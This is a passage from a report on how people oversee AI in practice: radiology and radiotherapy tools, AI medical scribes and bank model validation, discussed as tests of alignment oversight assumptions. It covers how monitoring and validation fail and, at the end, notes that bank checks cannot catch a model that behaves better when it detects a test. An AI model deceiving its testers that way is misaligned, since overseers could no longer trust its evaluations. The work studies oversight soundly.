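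The managers made their decisions largely by considering how much harm a mistake could do. The chest X-ray tool only changed the order in which radiologists read images, so a false alarm would do little harm as long as the tool did not miss urgent cases. The hospital's existing method for measuring brain tumours was so poor that one manager thought almost anything would be better. For the two breast cancer tools, the managers could not identify a benefit that would justify the risk. This is a reasonable way to use AI whose accuracy is uncertain, but it works only if people can predict the effects of its errors.

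The sandwiching experiments described earlier avoid this difficulty by using questions with known answers. At Urbanside, the people qualified to supply the answers were the overseers themselves, and they disagreed.

### Radiotherapy, where many errors are easy to see

A more favourable case comes from radiotherapy, which uses radiation to destroy tumours. Before treatment, staff outline the nearby healthy organs on up to a hundred slices of a CT scan so that they can keep the radiation away from those organs. This task is called contouring, and AI tools now draft the outlines. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 staff at five National Health Service (NHS) cancer centres in England, all with at least a year's experience of the tools. Eight were oncologists, who are responsible for approving the final outlines.

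All 32 interviewees reported benefits. One scientist said that contouring by hand had taken half an hour to two hours per patient, while AI produced a draft in five or ten minutes. An oncologist estimated that about three quarters of the drafts needed no changes, about a quarter needed small ones and about 2% had to be redone. Staff knew which cases the tools were likely to handle poorly, such as patients whose anatomy had been changed by surgery. At one centre, the tool confused left and right when patients lay face down.

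These professionals could check the output because the image showed both the organ and the line around it. The managers at Urbanside also had an image and an outline, but the edge of a brain tumour is much harder to define. In the NHS centres, oncologists still outlined the tumours themselves. So the judgement assumption can hold for one part of a task and fail for another that looks similar.

Staff may still have missed subtler errors, such as a slightly misplaced boundary. Baeza and colleagues did not compare the approved outlines with an independent set, so the study is better evidence that staff found the tools useful than that their checks were reliable.

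These interviews also complicate the authority assumption. An oncologist can reject any outline, but withdrawing the tool would be much harder. "We can't do without AI," one said, and a scientist said their centre was treating more patients than before and would need more staff to keep up without it. Switching off the AI at these centres would mean delays for patients or higher staffing costs, which is not the case in the off-switch game.

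### Are clinicians losing skills?

A few junior staff at the NHS centres had only done contouring with AI. Their seniors worried that people who had never drawn outlines by hand would not recognise a bad one, and insisted that trainees learn the manual method first. Baeza and colleagues think this makes staff less likely to accept the tool's outlines without question. It probably helps, but they did not test whether trainees keep the skill once AI does most of the drawing.

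The order of work may matter here. Urbanside's radiologists read each image before they saw the AI result, so they practised the whole task every time. In contouring, the human edits contours the AI has already drawn, which saves more time but gives less practice. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that the lung radiologists could come to reproduce the tool's errors if they routinely adopted its conclusions. They also argue that professionals can learn little from unexplained results.

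The evidence for skill loss in these studies is weak. It consists of professionals' worries and researchers' reasoning about what could happen. Neither study tested how people performed without AI before and after a period of using it, or compared new staff who had trained with and without it. Radiotherapy staff, however, said they now spent more time on treatment planning and on the tumour itself, so they may be getting better at those tasks while they practise contouring less. Mitchell and colleagues' broader claim that AI erodes overseers' skills is plausible here, but these interviews do not establish it.

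### Who checks the tools after purchase

The sameness assumption can fail even when nobody changes the model. At the time of the Urbanside studies, US regulators required vendors to freeze a model before approval and to seek further approval for updates. But a frozen model can become less accurate if a hospital buys a new scanner, changes its scanning settings or starts seeing different patients. This gradual loss of accuracy is often called drift.

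Between April and June 2024, Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, 10 in Europe and 6 in the United States, about how they watched for such changes. Ten were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. Many of the methods they described were therefore ones they had used before deployment and might use again. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the participants. All the participants had experience of AI or an interest in it, and radiologists with less interest may well do less monitoring.

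The most common way to check the AI was to go back through old cases and compare its result with the radiologist's report. This takes a lot of time, and one participant had done it without pay or recognised hours. Only one participant described using software to extract diagnoses from reports, and others doubted that such software was accurate enough. Some departments let users flag errors, or gave them a button to agree or disagree with each result. One radiologist objected that people tend to click when the AI is wrong but not when it is right, which makes the error rate misleading.

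Comparing AI results with radiologists' reports has a more basic problem. If radiologists see the AI result before they finish a report, as they did at Urbanside, it may influence what they write and make agreement look better than it should. A cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed will not show up as a disagreement.

Drift is hard to detect when a disease is rare, even with perfect labels. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and the share of cancers that a tool finds falls from 90% to 80%. The tool now misses twice as many cancers, but the average number missed per 1,000 mammograms rises only from 0.5 to 1. A department would have to review 10,000 mammograms to see the number rise from about 5 to about 10, and even that increase could be due to chance.

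Four participants suggested adding methods that need no ground truth. For example, a department can track how often a tool reports disease and investigate if the rate suddenly changes. This takes much less work than reviewing old cases, but it cannot by itself distinguish a failing tool from a change in the patients, so someone still has to find the cause. Participants were also unsure how to report what they found. One American radiologist said that the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and that the profession had not yet defined an AI "adverse event", medicine's term for harm from treatment.

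### How many hospitals test their models

Survey figures for US hospitals look more reassuring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic health records in 2024, and that most of these hospitals had evaluated at least some of their models. The survey covers models like the sepsis alerts in the previous section and is not a survey of imaging tools.

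| Share of hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% |

The second column is more useful for safety, because a hospital that tests one model out of ten counts in the first. It also helps explain the lower figures from an earlier study. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023, 61% of hospitals using such models had tested their accuracy on local data and 44% had tested for bias. These are close to Chang and colleagues' 2023 figures for all or most models, 63% and 44%. Testing did become more thorough over the year, but comparing the 61% with the 82% greatly exaggerates the improvement.

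The survey relied on one person at each hospital, typically the chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals responded. About 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested for bias. The published results do not show how good the tests were, so a brief check against a few old cases could count the same as a year of careful monitoring. Other reviews are less positive. Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found that hospitals and regulators made too little use of continuous monitoring. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) describe wide variation in local testing and monitoring in heart and stroke care.

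### What clinicians want to know about a model

Even a well-run test may not give clinicians the information they need. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance scores, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use a result and what to do next. An AUC measures a tool's performance across many patients, not whether a doctor should trust its result for a particular patient. Some clinicians learned what a system could do by experimenting with it.

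Only one of the eight was a radiologist, and the original interviews were about information needs, so the study offers limited evidence about daily practice in radiology. The interviews in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (Rainey, McFadden and Gill, 2026) are further removed from that practice. They involved six clinicians, none of them a radiologist, and seven members of the public in Northern Ireland, which had not yet adopted AI for lung cancer care. Both groups described the strong quality assurance they hoped for. The Dutch clinicians largely left it to their institutions to make sure AI was trustworthy, yet they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a doubtful result or an error.

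## AI medical scribes: checking fluent text under time pressure

Urbanside's radiologists often had no way to find out whether an AI result was right. Doctors who use an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, can check its output more easily because they have usually just witnessed what the draft describes. If good judgement depends on knowing the right answer, these doctors should review the drafts well.

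*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine in an English pilot. The clinician asks for the patient's consent, starts the recording and talks to the patient without typing much. The software converts the speech to text and identifies who said what, and a large language model turns the transcript into a structured note. The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it and files it in the patient's record. Some scribes are not connected to the record system, so the clinician has to copy the text across by hand.

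Older dictation software typed whatever the doctor chose to say. An AI scribe also selects what goes into the note, so it can leave out something important even if it transcribed every word correctly.

### What the signature involves

A scribe's text counts as a draft until a clinician approves it. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents from regulators, governments and health systems, 13 of them directly about scribes. In those 13, the clinician's review is the main safeguard. One English hospital promises patients in a leaflet that clinicians will "always review the notes", and Ontario's privacy commissioner wants scribes to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure.

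However, Atiku found few documents that specify how long a careful review should take, or whether clinicians should check the draft against their memory, the transcript or the recording. A signature shows who is responsible for a note, but not how long that person spent reading it.

Much of the checking relies on memory. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used a scribe, and shadowed five of them at work. The interviews took place in late 2024. One doctor had to keep a mental list of what the scribe had missed and what to delete, and was unsure whether to make the corrections between patients or at the end of the day, when they might have forgotten them.

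### Errors that users found

For the English study, Cresswell and colleagues interviewed 19 managers, suppliers and clinicians in a scoping phase, then 26 clinicians, secretaries and practice managers about the pilot itself. They also observed 16 hours of consultations at two general practices and two hospital clinics. Many clinicians spent substantial time between appointments deleting irrelevant detail from the AI-generated text and adding medication doses or parts of the patient's history. Some of the missing items, such as prescription numbers, had never been said aloud. Secretaries also made some of the corrections.

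American doctors had similar complaints. Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, interviewed 22 physicians from a pilot at Stanford, including two who had dropped out. Of the 33 comments about accuracy, 28 were negative, as were 16 of the 21 about completeness. These are counts of comments rather than doctors, so one doctor with many complaints could have a large effect on them.

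*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed account of errors. The researchers interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, 27 of whom had used the scribe in more than 50 visits. Half worked in primary care and the rest in other specialties. The interviewers showed them examples of edited drafts and asked why someone would make those changes.

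Some drafts attributed information to the wrong person. One recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, and another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy from when a nurse came into the room. Others turned a passing remark into a separate diagnosis. Clinicians also had to restore uncertainty that the drafts left out. One clinician would say "possibly this" and find the diagnosis written up as definite. Several had to add that the patient had denied certain symptoms, which can matter as much to a diagnosis as the symptoms that are present.

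Clinicians edited the scribe's notes to correct mistakes, but also to add details that insurers required, shorten wordy passages and protect themselves legally, for example by writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors. The interviewees all used the same product, and two of them also co-wrote the study.

Some errors are almost impossible to miss. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. The same clinic caught a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. This error is more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary line in a medical note.

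### Why omissions are harder to catch

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts for errors, scoring each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

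| Error in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts where the error scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm. Omissions were the most common error, but inventions were about twice as likely to be serious (9 of 41 inventions, compared with 7 of 64 omissions).

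Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than invented statements, because the doctor has to remember the missing fact without any prompt instead of just recognising that a sentence on the screen is wrong. A fluent draft with something under every heading makes omissions even harder to catch because it looks complete.

Scribes also tend to miss things that doctor and patient both know and so never mention. Fourteen of the 17 Toronto doctors described such omissions. One had talked to a patient with metastatic cancer about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. The cancer was the reason for the whole conversation, but it did not appear in the note.

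Using a scribe may weaken the memory doctors need to check its notes. Five of the Toronto doctors said they remembered cases less well. One said typing had also worked as a checklist, because a note that looked too short suggested they had forgotten to ask something. With a scribe, they might not notice the gap until the patient had left.

The Davis doctors rated drafts of their own consultations and could count only the omissions they noticed, so the true figure may be higher than the measured 18%. But they gave 28 of the 64 omissions a severity of just 1.

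Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) cites a study in which 70% of drafts contained at least one error. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026) cites another in which about 1.5% of sentences were invented. At that rate, if errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.985²⁰) of containing at least one invented sentence.

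Doctors' own notes have gaps too. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), assessors compared 18 AI notes with doctors' notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The sample is small, but the results suggest that a scribe can omit important facts and still omit fewer than a busy doctor would.

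### Time saved and time spent checking

Hospitals buy scribes largely to save clinicians time, but careful review uses up some of the time saved. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) reports on 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania who used a scribe for five weeks. Their average time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment. Adjusting for differences such as specialty and workload reduced the saving to 1.6 minutes. Meanwhile, the total length of their notes grew by about 20%.

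The 8.2 minutes include whatever checking the clinicians did in the record system, but the study did not measure how thorough that checking was. Two more minutes of review per note would have cancelled almost all of the gain. One participant said that checking and correcting already took at least as long as writing notes without the scribe. Another found that they had to correct the history section almost immediately, while the visit was "still fresh in memory".

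Other results are mixed. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites a study of five US academic health systems that found modest reductions in documentation time and a slight rise in visits. At Stanford, one doctor saved about five minutes on a 30-minute visit, while another thought editing slowed the work. The English participants reported no material time savings overall, though the pilot was short and some of the effort went into setting up the system.

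AI scribes can also create extra work for whoever reads the note next. An English GP said that reading a scribe's account of the previous consultation took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes.

The conflict gets worse if managers fill the saved time with more appointments. Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, interviewed 25 physicians at Davis, 18 of whom had used the scribe. One said that without the scribe, the clinic would probably schedule fewer patients for them. Another, in a specialty clinic, feared having to see more patients because colleagues assumed that "AI just writes your notes for you".

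Still, a scribe can be worth having even if it saves no time. All 16 comments about mental effort in the Stanford interviews were positive, and one doctor said of the scribe, "I don't know if it saved time, but it saved anxiety."

### How well review works

The Davis physicians themselves found every error in the table above, including those that could have caused serious harm, but they were rating the drafts for a safety check. A doctor hurrying to sign a note may read less carefully. *For the record* (2026), a review of research on AI in clinical documentation, reports that approval rates were highest for notes that clinicians drafted together with AI. This suggests that human editing improves a draft, although an approved note may still be incomplete.

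At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Those drafts may have needed no changes, since doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. Editing varied widely between doctors, with one changing 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. A doctor who changes very little may get good drafts, care less about style or not be reading closely, and the editing data can't show which.

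If 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error and doctors leave 14.9% of drafts unedited regardless of quality, roughly 0.8% of notes, or about 60 of the 7,545 in the pilot, would enter the record unedited with a potentially serious error. The real number could be lower, because doctors probably leave good drafts alone more often than bad ones. It could also be higher, because a doctor can fix the wording of a note and still miss the error.

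Interviews give some idea of how checking becomes less careful. Most of the Davis physicians said they trusted the scribe but verified its work. One admitted that their trust was "maybe too high". This doctor always looked at the assessment and plan and tried to read the history too. Another assumed that the scribe understood Pashto but could not check the note against what was said in that language. Several had seen uncorrected errors in colleagues' notes, and people may report other people's lapses more readily than their own.

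None of these doctors described a point at which they stopped checking. It seems more likely that reviewers gradually concentrate on the sections they consider most important, a shortcut that software developers also take with AI-written code. The studies did not follow the same clinicians long enough to show whether this happens. Ekstrom calls it an open question whether automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects the review of scribes' notes as it does other medical decisions.

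People who have not used a scribe at work are more optimistic that clinicians will check its notes. *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* (Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 52 doctors, nurses, respiratory therapists and other staff at the University of California, Los Angeles, before its hospitals introduced scribes in intensive care. The participants, who each saw a live demonstration, worried about noise, accents and surveillance, but few expected clinicians to neglect editing. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* (2026), junior doctors who had tried a scribe only in a simulation also expected to review everything.

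These expectations are sincere, but they are poor evidence of how carefully people will check drafts. After seeing one demonstration, people can easily promise to read every draft, but keeping that promise is much harder at the end of a long shift when the last hundred drafts were fine. Better scribes could make this problem worse, because users who see fewer absurd mistakes have fewer reminders to check.

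A doctor's experience with a scribe can also go out of date. Atiku cites tests in south-west England in which every scribe made errors in its summaries and suppliers' accuracy varied as they updated their software. A doctor who has learned which mistakes to look for may therefore look for the wrong ones after an update, which is a problem for the sameness assumption.

### Readers who were not in the room

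The authority assumption mostly holds for these doctors. They can rewrite or delete a draft, and some English and Californian doctors gave up their scribes. The judgement assumption is also more plausible here than in radiology because the doctor was present for the conversation, but doctors can still make mistakes. When a Toronto doctor found something unfamiliar in a draft, they could not tell whether they had missed the patient saying it or the scribe had made it up, and said, "I guess it could be 50/50."

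People who read the note later are less able to check it, because they were not present for the visit. One Davis physician worried that if medical students used scribes, supervising doctors would sign AI-drafted notes of patient conversations they had not heard. This was a prediction, because only fully qualified physicians at Davis could use the scribe when the interviews began. But another doctor there, having seen the mistakes AI made in their own notes, had already become wary of referrals from colleagues who used it.

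## Banks: how risk officers validate models they did not build

Large banks employ people whose main job is to look for faults in models that somebody else built, whereas doctors have to check a scribe's notes between patients. These validators come close to the attentive, expert overseer that alignment research tends to assume, and they often have more authority than the nurses at Duke did. However, banks developed their validation methods mostly for models they had built themselves, and they increasingly buy AI from vendors who disclose little about it.

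Banks use models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default and flagging payments that look like money laundering. Model risk is the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or used for a purpose it does not suit. Model risk management is the set of procedures for keeping that risk acceptable. The main US text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which three federal regulators issued together on 17 April 2026.

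### From inventory to withdrawal

A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules.

The bank then sorts its models into tiers by importance. Under SR 26-2, a model's importance depends on how much business it affects and what the bank uses it for. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks high. The bank may only need to list a minor model and watch for signs that it has become more important.

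The next step is validation, an independent check that the model is sound and fit for its use, normally done before anyone relies on it. Validators examine the model's design, data and assumptions, which the guidance calls evaluating conceptual soundness. They also compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default within a year. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely push the total above about 230, so 260 defaults would be a strong sign of a problem. But a recession can raise defaults everywhere, so the validator has to work out whether the model or the economy is responsible. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

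Validators are supposed to provide "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who can get the model changed. SR 26-2 lists three requirements: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The nurses at Duke lacked that standing and influence.

After launch, the bank monitors the model against thresholds it has set. If performance falls too far, SR 26-2 suggests adjusting the model, recalibrating it, rebuilding it or adding an overlay, which is a correction applied to its output. The guidance also mentions limits on use, but it leaves the grounds for withdrawing a model altogether to each bank's policy. PwC's *Every Model Matters*, a collection of accounts by staff at three German institutions, gives examples of such policies. Deka, a securities services group, treats taking a model out of service as a stage in the model's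 life cycle. KfW, a development bank, uses its model inventory to manage both the launch and removal of models.

### Three lines of defence

Banks usually divide this work among three groups, known as lines of defence. The first line is the business units and developers who build, own and use the model. The second is validators and other risk staff. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs but generally do not repeat the validation.

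Banks separate the first line from the second because people in the first line have reasons to be optimistic about a model. A lending team may gain from a model that lets it approve more loans, and developers are attached to their own designs. At Commerzbank, a large commercial bank, the second line sets the standards for AI models, validates them independently and makes the final decision on how to classify their risk. The first line runs the bank's AI strategy and keeps the inventory complete.

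In practice the lines are less separate. PwC says the second line has a reputation as a bottleneck and argues that validators should give advice earlier to speed up AI projects. Early advice can prevent expensive mistakes, but a validator who has helped to shape a model may find it harder to criticise later. PwC is a consultancy that sells services to banks, and the contributors were describing their own employers. The collection is therefore better evidence of how these systems are meant to work than of how well they work.

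Model validators also do not always review AI systems. Deka treats many AI systems as software rather than models and tests them during software development, although its staff recommend using model validators' expertise for critical applications. KfW keeps separate inventories of AI applications and models, which it regularly compares. When KfW's contribution was written, no single department was responsible for managing AI across the bank.

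### What SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had shaped model risk management at US banks since 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

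A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, so it applies to a neural network that scores a loan application but not to a language model that drafts the memo recommending the same loan. The regulators expect banks to decide for themselves how to control anything the guidance does not cover.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded a statement on models for detecting money laundering, guidance on credit scoring, and a handbook booklet that had asked examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk. It announced that the three agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. An OCC report quoted in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged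 Sword To Banks* lists validation among the challenges of more advanced AI because the industry's approaches are still evolving.

Other guidance has begun to fill the gap. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). By October, six people familiar with the matter had told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*) that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

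The most relevant document for validators is a framework from the OCC (2026) for examining banks' use of what the regulator calls "Super Intelligence", including agents. It covers permitted uses, human controls, vendor risk, testing and independent challenge, and has a section on extending model risk management to these systems. US examiners therefore have a framework for the AI that SR 26-2, the main guidance for validators, still excludes.

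### Who the explanations are for

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. Twelve worked at banks (two of them at development banks), five at AI vendors, two at consultancies and one at an electronic money company. None is listed as a model validator, though two had internal regulatory roles. The study is therefore mostly about what people who build, sell and use AI think it needs before a bank can adopt it.

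The interviewers asked participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and then to explain their order. They used the rankings to start a discussion and did not analyse them statistically. Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding came next, because participants saw it as necessary for getting a model used. One developer said that "no one will consume it" if he could not communicate what he was doing.

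This developer had built a credit model for a bank in Asia, using unusual data such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. To explain the model, he showed the business team charts made with SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. The team was used to simpler statistical models and did not understand the charts, so he sorted the inputs by hand according to whether their effect was straightforward, inverse or complex.

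To see how SHAP works, suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of default for the average applicant. Knowing only that an applicant has a low income raises the prediction to 16%, knowing only that they have high debts raises it to 14%, and knowing both raises it to 26%. Low income adds 6 percentage points if it is considered first and 12 if it is considered second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 9. High debt adds 4 or 10, so SHAP assigns it 7. Together these account for the full increase of 16 points. But the two facts would add only 10 points separately, and the SHAP values do not show that the other 6 come from the combination.

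Many of these explanations are for regulators. An employee of an AI vendor said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly". An executive at another vendor, in a market with weaker regulation, said he did not really get questions about how the model worked. Two project managers at a European bank believed that the European authorities do not allow black-box models in decision-making. That is probably too strong, since *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), mentions an Italian bank that has used machine learning to calculate its regulatory capital.

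An explanation can satisfy a regulator without accurately describing how the model works. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that methods like SHAP can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, and that small changes in the data can produce very different explanations. There is no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct. One of Evite's participants used a language model to turn SHAP results into plain language, which can introduce more errors. Another warned that such an explanation might have little to do with the input, and had people check the results by hand. Reasoning traces can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

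### Validating a vendor's model

The access assumption is weakest when a bank buys its AI. Vendors may refuse to explain how a model works or how they trained it because they consider this a trade secret. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it.

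Regulators have responded differently. SR 11-7 let banks rely more on comparisons with other models and on tests of how a vendor model's output changes with its inputs. Japan's guidance allows validators to use the best information available if necessary. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must fully understand a vendor's model before considering it fit for purpose. This rule is clear, but applied literally it would exclude large language models, because even their developers do not fully understand them. SR 26-2 states that banks should still understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, but acknowledges that they may not receive the code, data or methodology.

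Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, discuss validation under SR 11-7 in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025). They see the missing information as only part of the problem. The models behind generative AI learned from so much data that, in their view, checking its integrity is "virtually impossible". The table compares the position of validators for the two kinds of model.

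| What the validator wants to check | Model built by the bank | Generative model from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Can examine it | Usually cannot get it, and could not check it all |
| Design | Can question the developers and read their records | Has limited details from the vendor and published research |
| Reproducibility | Can usually rerun the model and get the same result | May get different text from the same prompt |
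| Changes | Can require approval and a record | Depends partly on notice from the vendor |
| Performance in the bank's own use | Can test it | Can test it |

Validators can still learn a lot from the last row. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest making small changes to a document's wording to see whether the meaning of the model's summary changes, and looking for types of document that the model handles badly. They also recommend comparing the model with a simpler one to see whether the added complexity is worth it. To look for invented facts, a validator can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. This misses errors that the model repeats every time, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend that people also check a sample of the output.

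Controls on use can compensate for some of what validators do not know. The bank can restrict a model to one approved task, train its users, keep records of what they ask it, and require an expert to review its output before anyone makes a decision. However, these experts face the same time pressure as doctors reviewing a scribe's notes. One participant in Evite's study said staff who investigate financial crime had to clear cases in one to three days.

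Better models can reduce that pressure. *Scratching the Surface of Responsible AI in Financial Services* (Skouloudis and Venkatraman, 2025) cites HSBC's report of 60% fewer false alarms from the AI it uses to screen 1.35 billion transactions a month. That spares investigators a lot of work, but the figure does not measure how much money laundering the system misses.

### When the vendor changes the model

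Skouloudis and Venkatraman interviewed 15 professionals at European banks, insurers, pension funds and other financial firms, some of them recruited through one researcher's contacts. The interviewees included security, data and strategy staff, an AI governance officer, and a risk and compliance officer. Several said their firms had mature controls for older kinds of AI, which one security officer's organisation had used for 10 to 15 years. All were more concerned about generative AI.

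These interviews contain some of the best evidence against the sameness assumption. An engineer at a Dutch pension fund complained that suppliers released AI features already switched on. One Dutch organisation had blocked Microsoft's generative AI tools for this reason and spent six months assessing the risks before enabling them. Another participant said their firm had to revise its internal safeguards whenever a provider changed its AI service, because a changed model might access data it had no permission to use. The head of AI at a trading platform said it was "impossible for us to update all the models" within seconds of a vendor changing its privacy or access rules.

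Banks require staff to review and approve changes to the bank's own models, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change when AI updates itself on new data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend retesting after any change to the model, its data or the system it runs on, which a bank can do only if it knows about the change.

Even when vendors announce changes, validators may not keep up. A compliance officer in the study called approval within eight weeks "lucky and fast", and some trials took half a year. A data manager worried about new versions arriving every five months. At that pace, a vendor could replace a model before the bank had finished approving it. Validators can run the same test cases regularly and investigate if the answers change. This can reveal a change the vendor did not announce, but only if it affects the chosen cases. A strategy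 officer at a Dutch financial technology firm similarly recommended periodic audits of inputs and outputs, along with random checks.

Slow approval can lead staff to use tools that nobody has entered in the inventory, which validators then cannot check. The Dutch engineer compared locking down AI tools to "trying to get salt out of the ocean", because staff find ways around the restrictions and later ask for an exemption.

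*Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (Hu, Yao and Lu, 2025) describes how professionals handle the compliance risks of using language models when they have little official guidance. It draws on interviews with 24 people from eight industries, recruited between July and September 2024, and concentrates on fields such as law and healthcare. Finance was one of the eight industries, but the paper does not give the number of participants who worked in it, so it offers only indirect evidence about banks. Many participants removed names and other details from their prompts and treated every output as an unverified draft. One analyst said that this did not improve efficiency and only added to the "auditing" workload. A company lawyer said the firm had no formal AI policy and described working in a "gray area".

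### What banks have that AI evaluations often lack

Developers usually run alignment evaluations on their own models. Outside evaluators can report a problem, but they rarely have the authority to delay a release. A bank's validators also work for the company whose models they check, so they are not fully independent either. But they do not answer for a model's commercial success as its owners do, and auditors review their work. Effective challenge also requires that they be able to get a model changed.

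Banks also decide in advance what counts as failure. The monitoring plan that Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend sets out measures of performance, acceptable limits for each and what to do if the model falls outside them. This makes it harder for a business unit to argue that a bad result is not bad enough to matter. The simpler model that validators used for comparison might also serve as a replacement, which would make withdrawal easier than it would be for the English radiotherapy centres. However, the bankers in these studies talked much more about approving AI than about withdrawing it, so it is unclear how often a breached limit leads a bank to stop using a model.

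A third difference is that validators approve a model for a particular use. Under SR 26-2, even an accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it. Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment mostly tests the model itself, which is hard to reconcile with this principle. But the banks' approach is also harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because one model may have more uses than validators can test in time.

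Bank validation is not designed to catch a model that deceives its testers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend checking that a model gives consistent output in the test and production systems, but the check is meant to find technical differences between the two systems, not a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for loans because the bank eventually finds out who defaulted, whereas there may be no record of whether an AI system has deceived someone.

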